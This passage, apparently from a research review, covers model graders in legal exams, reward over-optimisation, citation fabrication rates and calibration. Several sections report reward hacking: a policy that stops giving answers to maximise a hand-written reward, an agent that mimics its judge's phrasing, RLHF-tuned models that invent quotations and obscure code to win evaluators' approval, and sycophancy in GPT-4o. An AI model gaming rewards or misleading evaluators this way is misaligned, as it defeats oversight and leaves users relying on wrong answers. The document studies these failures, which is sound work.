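Several studies compare model graders with legal experts who marked the same texts. The worst result for a model grader comes from a study of the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. Part of the exam is to write a judgment on a set of facts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models took the 2025 exam. The official committee marked their work, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria from the committee's documents and the correct legal analysis.

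| Author of the judgment | Committee's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Committee on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. Among other faults, the committee found citations to articles that don't exist and, in the judgment written by GPT-4.1, a legal problem that wasn't part of the case. The two graders nearly agreed on the language of the two stronger judgments. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the committee, which found the faults only on closer reading.

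GPT-4o ranked two of the three pairs in the same order as the committee, a pairwise accuracy of 67%, although its marks were between 51 and 77 points too high. The study covers only three texts and one older grader, so it can't provide an error rate for newer models. But it shows that a grader can miss false statements of law even when it has a reference analysis.

A newer grader did much better on German exams. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected 45 solutions to exam cases. People working alone wrote a third, people using AI wrote another third, and language models wrote the rest. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source, and GPT-5.4-mini marked it using a rubric and a reference solution.

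The model's marks correlated at 0.76 with the human reviewers' average marks and were no higher or lower overall. They typically differed from those averages by 10.8 points out of 100, which is modest given that the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were typically 24 points apart.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace a reviewer. They compared the model with each reviewer in turn to see which came closer to the other reviewers' marks, with a small allowance in the model's favour. Two of six models did well enough against three of the five reviewers to pass on human-written solutions, but none passed on model-written ones. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with reviewers on whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on model-written ones.

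Even the passes are tentative, because there were so few reviewers and solutions. The failures matter more for reward models, which mostly score text written by other models. A grader that assesses students' essays well may be less reliable when a language model's errors appear in fluent, well-organised text.

Models can also identify an omission and still mark more leniently than a strict examiner. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but left out Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the question. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 marks out of 10 and the other two gave them 6 to 8, and the official marking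 rules don't settle who was right.

None of the 26 models matched the strict examiner's marks, and 22 gave marks in or near the lenient range. The three models that Akarajaradwong and colleagues studied most closely all mentioned the missing section in their explanations. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the panel will therefore tend to pick a lenient one. In a brief, where the court needs the authority as well as the conclusion, the strict examiner's standard may be better.

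Agreement with experts also depends on what is being judged. In *AppellateGen* (2026), language models wrote appeal judgments, another model graded them, and four legal experts reviewed the grader's work on 50 cases. The grader's correlation with the experts was 0.77 on whether the verdict was consistent with the real one, but only 0.45 on the facts.

Two other studies are more favourable. Chae and colleagues gave a model grader the official answers to questions about fire-safety law, and it agreed with people 88.3% of the time. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict. In *BriefMe* (2025), experts rated how well a model and several human assessors had scored headings and arguments in legal briefs. The model averaged 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on the two tasks, better than any of the human assessors. But the scoring was about how effective an argument is, and a heading can be very effective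 even if the cases cited beneath it are invented.

### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

A judge's accuracy depends on how different the two answers are. The Chinese benchmark requires a clear gap in score, and the Victorian benchmark discards ties. Two drafts of a brief from the same language model will often be closer in quality and may contain the same mistake. Opus's 82.66% on writing therefore probably overstates how well it would choose between them.

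Mistakes also accumulate when a judge chooses among many drafts. Suppose only one of sixteen drafts is sound, and the judge picks it over any other draft 82.66% of the time. In a knockout contest, the sound draft has to win four rounds, which will happen only 47% of the time if the judge's errors are independent.

An overall accuracy percentage doesn't show which errors a reward model catches. The Chinese benchmark includes 28 pairs of reports on similar cases, a task in which an invented case would be a serious fault. A reward model could miss every invented case and still choose the better report if that report was also more complete. To estimate the risk that the model would miss an invented case in a brief, a lawyer would need its accuracy on pairs that differ only in whether a cited case exists.

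The better of two answers can still be wrong. In one sentencing question, the reference answer is 16 months, the preferred answer is 18 and the rejected answer is 30. Eighteen months may be a reasonable prediction, but it would be a false statement of the sentence the court imposed.

Another pair concerns a Chinese safety bureau that fined a company 70,000 yuan because its welders had not obtained certificates. The question is what the bureau should do if the company doesn't pay. The preferred answer correctly gives the 3% daily surcharge and its cap, while the rejected answer is vague about both. Neither mentions that, according to the reference answer, the bureau has only three months to ask a court to enforce the fine. A reward model that picks the preferred answer is correct under the benchmark's rules, but an official who relied on that answer could miss the deadline and lose the right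 to collect the money.

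## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score?

During tuning, the policy's answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it overrates, whereas the answers in a benchmark stay the same however they are scored. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into three parts:

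score = true quality + bias + noise

Training can raise the score through any of the three.

### Selecting for errors

Noise alone is enough to make the winning draft look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the case where quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve:

expected quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

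Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus random noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring of sixteen drafts will then score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 points above average, because noise accounts for half of its lead.

More selection still helps in this case. The highest-scoring of 64 drafts will on average be better than the highest-scoring of 16, though by less than the difference in their scores. Quality can fall only with another kind of error, such as scores that are far too high for a few drafts. Suppose 2% of a policy's drafts cite an invented case so convincingly that the reward model ranks them above every sound draft. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts then has a 28% chance of being one of them, and the highest-scoring of 64 has a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance further because it makes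 the policy write such drafts more often.

### Quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score, which they called the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

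Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N sampling, the improvement in quality over a random draft peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The KL divergence is roughly ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for sixteen drafts. If quality peaked at sixteen drafts, then by about 4,200 drafts the winner would be no better than a draft picked at random. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt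 and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise more. Penalising the policy for drifting from the original model had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

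Their gold standard was another reward model, so the experiment shows that two models increasingly disagreed but doesn't directly measure factual errors. Later work has used stronger judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a rubric. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of questions with physician-written rubrics.

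The average score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, Claude's average fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Claude may have been too strict throughout, but a constant bias can't explain why its scores fell as GPT-4o-mini's rose. A bias that grew as the answers changed could explain it, but the policy's late answers also became more repetitive and template-like, which suggests that their quality did decline.

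As a fix, Yang, Guo and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no single criterion always earns a reward. On the science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but that policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes it in DPO and similar methods. The study used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

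*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a result from Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, on AI agents that improve themselves using a model judge's feedback. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the pass rate was 100% when the system exploited the judge and 68.1% when it didn't, a difference of 15 cases. The failures Wahi describes include outputs that mimicked the judge's phrasing. Wahi observed one system and did not run a controlled experiment.

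### How much do more labels help?

A developer can postpone the peak by collecting more comparisons, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average.

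If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%, and doubling that to 600,000 adds less than 3%. By the same formula, training should stop when drift reaches about ln(pM), because further drift adds risk without increasing the possible gain.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, a curve based on √(ln M) explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best attainable gain. The curve still fit when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments did not test the effect of a bias shared by all annotators, which more comparisons wouldn't correct.

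### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

In the Chinese benchmark's best-of-four test, judges with higher pairwise accuracy also chose better answers. Training differs from this test because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers a policy is likely to write. Suppose one reward model gives three likely drafts 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If both rank the drafts correctly, their pairwise accuracy is the same, but the first gives the policy very little signal to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore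 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy much more slowly than a very inaccurate one, and that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. In some of the paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model gave better results than training on the true reward. In legal text, for example, a reward model might score real citations far above the crude fakes a weak policy writes, but only slightly above the more plausible fakes of a strong one.

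This argument concerns how quickly training changes the model, but the direction of the change still depends on the reward model's accuracy. The less accurate the reward model, the more likely the score is to rise without any real improvement.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, including on factuality. The evidence is weak because the study used small T5 models and a single dataset, and other reward models graded the results. The reward models used to train for factuality were 64% to 77% accurate. The one that graded factuality was only 77.8% accurate on its test items, so its scores can't reliably show that training with a less accurate reward model produced more factual answers.

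### Rewarding the look of legal writing

The most direct legal experiment is by Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that has no connection to legal correctness:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

The score measures each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average, capped at three. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

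The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. They cover subjects such as hearsay, personal jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The model was prompted to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Sahoo and Shenk trained on 476 questions and tested on 320 others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
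| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those in the required format | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |

The reward rose steadily during training while correctness stayed flat or fell. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476.

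The loss of accuracy comes entirely from missing answers. The model answered only about 35 of the 320 questions in the required format, and 65.7% of those answers were right. This is only weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before, because the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On the smaller test set, the model answered only five questions and got one right.

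Sahoo and Shenk prove that never giving an answer is an optimal strategy for such a reward if omitting the answer doesn't change the other features. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the policy's long answers averaged about 1.0 in the second half of training. A bonus for correctness would have to exceed roughly 2 points before a short correct answer could score as high as the long ones.

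A more mundane possibility is that the model ran out of room. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, but the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half. Since the prompt asked for the answer at the end, the limit may have cut it off. Testing the model again with a higher limit would help show whether this happened or the model learned to avoid committing itself. In either case, the reward caused the failure, because it favored longer responses and gave no credit for including an answer.

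The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights. More importantly, the researchers wrote the reward by hand. A reward model trained on lawyers' choices would presumably give correctness some weight, so the experiment shows an extreme case and doesn't estimate what ordinary preference tuning does to legal answers.

The citation results need careful reading because the paper changed. In an earlier workshop abstract, Sahoo and Shenk described 89.3% of the trained model's citations as structurally implausible. The later version reports that all 12 case names extracted from the answers pass the structural check, and that the average plausibility rate is only 10.7% because answers without any citation count as zero. The earlier figure is exactly 100% minus that average, so it probably measured the share of answers with no citation the program could read.

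Passing the check is very little evidence that a case exists. A case name passes if each party's name has at least three characters. A full citation passes if the reporter is a known one and the volume, page and year fall within set ranges. The invented *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999), would pass. *Varghese*, at 925 F.3d 1339, would fail, but only because the check rejects every volume above 600. It would also reject the real decisions in volume 925.

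Five of the 12 extracted names were *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the program kept only one word for each party, so "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a correct reference to *International Shoe v. Washington*. Sahoo and Shenk didn't look the cases up in a database, so the number of invented ones is unknown.

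### Learning to convince evaluators

Tuning would do more harm by making wrong answers harder to recognise than by leaving answers out, because a missing answer is easy to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen. They tuned one small model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether each came from before or after tuning. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

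For the story questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on general chat preferences and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people tended to check programs.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
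|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After tuning, people approved of the models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The last column covers questions that the models got wrong both before and after tuning, so the increase in approval there doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The tuned story model argued more consistently for its wrong choices and invented more convincing evidence. In one example, it made up quotations with statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the tests people thought to write.

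If the same happened with legal drafts, annotators would notice a smaller share of the errors as training went on. A developer who measured that share before tuning might find it much lower afterwards.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. The policy received only the beginning of each story, and according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing better.

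Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first setup in the table, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Tuning now raised accuracy from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long source. But their paper didn't mention this limit and presented the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues argue that a developer would normally treat the missing stories as a serious bug. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about standard training.

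The reply applies more strongly to legal drafts than to story questions. An annotator who compares two briefs without opening a case database lacks the source needed to check them, much like a reward model that isn't given the story. The critique also doesn't refute all of the original result, since Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two setups. The programming setup had milder flaws. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

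### When tuning makes answers more accurate

The rise from 49% to 72% is the clearest evidence here that preference tuning can make a model more truthful. Both figures come from the same model, before and after training, so the switch to Llama 3.1 can't explain the rise. The switch does complicate the comparison with the original experiment, so Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and prompts but without the full stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which means most of the improvement depended on access to the stories.

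That version also didn't reproduce the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy. Some of the difference between the two studies must therefore come from the newer model or the new prompts, which the researchers didn't test separately.

Wen and colleagues also trained the same kinds of policy with the true answers as the reward. Correctness improved, and when these policies were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. Since the main change was the reward, this is good evidence that flaws in the original reward, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the misleading arguments.

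The curves of Gao and colleagues and of Yang, Guo and colleagues also show a real improvement at first. The medical policy's answers got better for about 240 steps according to the stronger judge, which was not used in training. A developer with an independent measure of accuracy could stop near the peak, but the training score alone would not show that the peak had passed.

### User approval as a reward

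OpenAI had a public failure of this kind when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

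OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

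The update looked good on standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The trial used much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault in that reward.

This case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The case is still useful because it involves a commercial system, while most of the other evidence comes from small research models.

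Another weakness of user ratings in legal work is that a user may rate an answer before anyone discovers its errors. A lawyer who asks for authority that a bankruptcy stay suspends a time limit may well give a thumbs-up to a paragraph that cites *Varghese*. The court or the opposing side may discover weeks later that the case does not exist, when the rating will already be in the training data.

### Guessing and calibration

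Models also invent facts for reasons unrelated to annotators' preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false statements arise in initial training wherever a model can't distinguish them from facts, and persist because most tests reward guessing. An invented case in a tuned model's brief therefore doesn't show that preference tuning caused it.

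The incentive to guess comes from the scoring. If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9. A high penalty would be reasonable for a citation in a brief, where a single invented case can lead to sanctions.

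*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how such tests are scored, because they expect that adding a few hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

A reward model can create the same incentive to answer without support. The Skywork model, for example, almost always scored an unsupported answer above a refusal. *Better Call Reward* produced the opposite behaviour because its reward was higher for long non-answers than for short answers. In both cases, whether the policy answers depends on what the reward favours, so a lawyer can infer little from it about whether the law is settled.

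Tuning can also damage calibration without changing how many statements are right. Suppose a model makes 100 statements of law. It states 60 firmly, of which 57 are right, and hedges the other 40, of which 24 are right. If tuning removes the hedges, 81 of the 100 statements are still right, but the reader can no longer tell which 40 need checking most.

Tuning has a similar effect on the model's probabilities. When training penalizes drift from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 60% of the original model's drafts state that the stay suspends the time limit and 40% state that it doesn't, and these figures fairly reflect the model's uncertainty. The reward model scores the first answer 0.5 points higher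 because it agrees with the request. With β = 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 223 to 1, so the tuned policy gives the first answer 99.6% of the time. A firm that generated twenty drafts to see whether they agreed would find that nearly all of them did, although the policy had learned nothing new about the law.

This effect has been asserted more often than measured. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* states that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, and links this to annotators' preference for confident answers. The length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues isolates one cause, because the runs differed only in the penalty. Calibration got worse with the penalty but not without it, so preference tuning doesn't always harm calibration. However, one small experiment can't show how often it does.

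## How accurate is legal and other professional text from current models?

Lawyers use finished systems, which combine initial training, several kinds of tuning and often a search tool. Most studies of accuracy test these finished systems, so their error rates help a lawyer decide how far to trust a draft. They don't show how much preference tuning raised or lowered those rates. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model before and after preference tuning. Few studies of legal accuracy test a model before and after further training, and in those that do, the training includes more than preference tuning.

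### Early chatbots and research tools

In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports the hallucination rates as 58% for ChatGPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2.

Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial research tools, which search a legal database before they answer. They found a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%, as cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that vendors had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations.

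These figures are out of date because both the models and the products have changed, but the problem remains. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues measured how fabrication has changed over time by giving the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented cases.

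The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted only fabricated citations, such as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, a reference that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The difference between the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 rates is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

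Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If a model fabricates each citation with probability p, independently of the others, then for n citations

P(at least one fabricated) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Fabrication rate | Document with 20 citations | Document with 60 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 6.57% | 74% | 98% |
| 1.23% | 22% | 52% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 3% |

A lawyer who wanted at most a 1% chance of a fabricated case among 20 citations would need a model that fabricates at most about one citation in 2,000.

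Errors probably aren't independent, since a model may invent several cases for a difficult request and none for an easy one. If the citations in each document were either all real or all false, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's documents would contain a fabrication. For documents with 20 citations, the true figure is probably between that and the 74% expected if errors were independent.

Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document. If a model halves its fabrication rate but doubles its citations, a lawyer has the same number of fabricated citations to find and more real ones to check.

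Newer models also cite less famous cases. Other courts had typically cited the cases in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, and those in GPT-4o's as few as 105 times. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and still had the lowest fabrication rate.

### Invented statutes

The newest models do far better on a similar test with statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions taken from the decisions of three Thai courts. It checked the statute sections each model cited against a database of 106,041 sections in 5,912 laws, leaving out citations that couldn't be confirmed or ruled out this way.

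The table shows how often models invented sections when answering from memory. It also gives their scores out of 10, which three language models assigned using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

| Model | Invented sections, from memory | Score from memory | Score with a search tool | Score when given the right sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
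| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 | 7.19 | 7.55 | 7.89 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3 of 3,995 | 6.64 | 7.68 | 7.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 6.25 | 7.03 | 7.56 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 2.91 | 5.43 | 6.48 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 3.08 | 4.80 | 5.89 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0% | 1.23 | 1.45 | 2.78 |

Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. If errors are independent, its true rate of inventing sections on such questions is probably below 0.05%, so a document with 20 citations would have at most about a 1% chance of containing an invented one. Claude models helped select and prepare the questions, which might have affected the scores, but the count of invented sections comes from a database.

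Further training on law helped much less than using a stronger model. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal is a version of GLM 5.3 Flash that its developer trained further for legal work. The extra training cut the share of invented sections only from 14.9% to 11.1%, and the model's score when answering from memory fell slightly. With the search tool, it made 16.1 searches per question instead of 10.3, and its score rose by 0.63 points.

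Another legal model, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, made no searches even with a search tool available, although the model it was built on made 2.9 per question. The legal version invented 19.4% of its citations. All 13 proprietary models invented almost no sections when they could search.

These results may not carry over to a US brief, because models seem to cite statutes more accurately than cases. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent mentioned in 189 exam answers by three older models and found that 14.8% of the references to laws were false, compared with 66.9% of the references to precedents. The gap between GPT-5.1 on US cases and Claude Fable 5.1 on Thai statutes could therefore come from the newer model, the easier kind of authority, or both. Running the 92 prompts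 of Liu and colleagues on the newest models would help separate the two explanations.

### Real authorities, wrong propositions

A legal citation can be wrong because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. They then used GPT-5.4 to classify 5,140 citations from the answers to 350 of those questions. It classified 53.2% as correct, 1.6% as non-existent, and 45.2% as real laws or rulings that didn't support the claim.

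There were about 28 misrepresented authorities for every invented one. Checking only whether each source exists would have given an error rate of 1.6% instead of 46.8%.

Citation accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 90.3% of its citations correct, compared with 23.1% for an Nvidia model. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations would have an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong or invented authority at GPT-5.4's rate.

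GPT-5.4 graded its own citations as well as the other models', so its classifications needed an outside check. A legal expert and two students verified the citations in a sample of answers without knowing which model had written them. They agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer contained a bad citation in 91% of cases, and found no false alarms. Relative to the expert's scores, GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers more harshly than most others.

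The models in this test are older than the best ones in NitiBench+, and they couldn't look anything up. A current model with a search tool should do better. But searching creates a different risk, because the results may not include an authority that supports the point.

Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions, to test what models do when the correct answer is missing. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick the case's holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

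Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 88.2% of the time on the original questions. When the correct holding was missing, it picked a wrong one 37.8% of the time. The other five general language models picked a wrong one more often, up to 85.6% of the time for the older GPT-4o-mini. If the right authority were missing from one search in ten, even at Gemini's rate, nearly 4% of all searches would return a wrong holding for that reason alone.

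This resembles *Mata*, where the lawyers wanted authority for a point and ChatGPT supplied it. The problem is hard to detect from ordinary accuracy scores because most legal tests include the correct answer among the options.

Demir used inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so the best models might abstain more often. However, Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in the subjects the training covered.

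### Outdated law and wrong conclusions

A model can also give a citation that is correct in every detail but apply the wrong version of the law. In one NitiBench+ question, a woman dies without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claims a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Thai Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text cites the right section but wrongly concludes that the sister should be paid.

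Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models the correct sections of the law, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once as they stand today. In 428 questions, an amendment had changed the rule that decided the question. On these, today's text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 and the measure of whether the models cited the right sections by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amendments that changed only the wording had no effect on the score.

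The average loss is modest because the outcome is often the same under either version of the law. But lawyers need to know which cases are exceptions, and checking section numbers won't identify them. Such cases could be common in disputes about past events, since about half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed.

Models also reach wrong conclusions from the right law. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the proprietary models the correct version of the sections the court had relied on, the models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. Invented, misrepresented or outdated sources can't explain the other 8% to 28%. Some of those answers may be defensible, but a client who relied on one would have expected the wrong result.

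A count of false citations also leaves out errors of omission, since a memo may omit the decisive exception without containing a false citation. With the search tool, the proprietary models found between 69% and 88% of the sections that the courts had relied on.

### Good answers and correct answers

Reward models and human annotators usually score an answer's overall quality, so it would help if better-looking answers were also more accurate. The Colombian study compared correctness with relevance to the question, a quality that judges are often told to reward.

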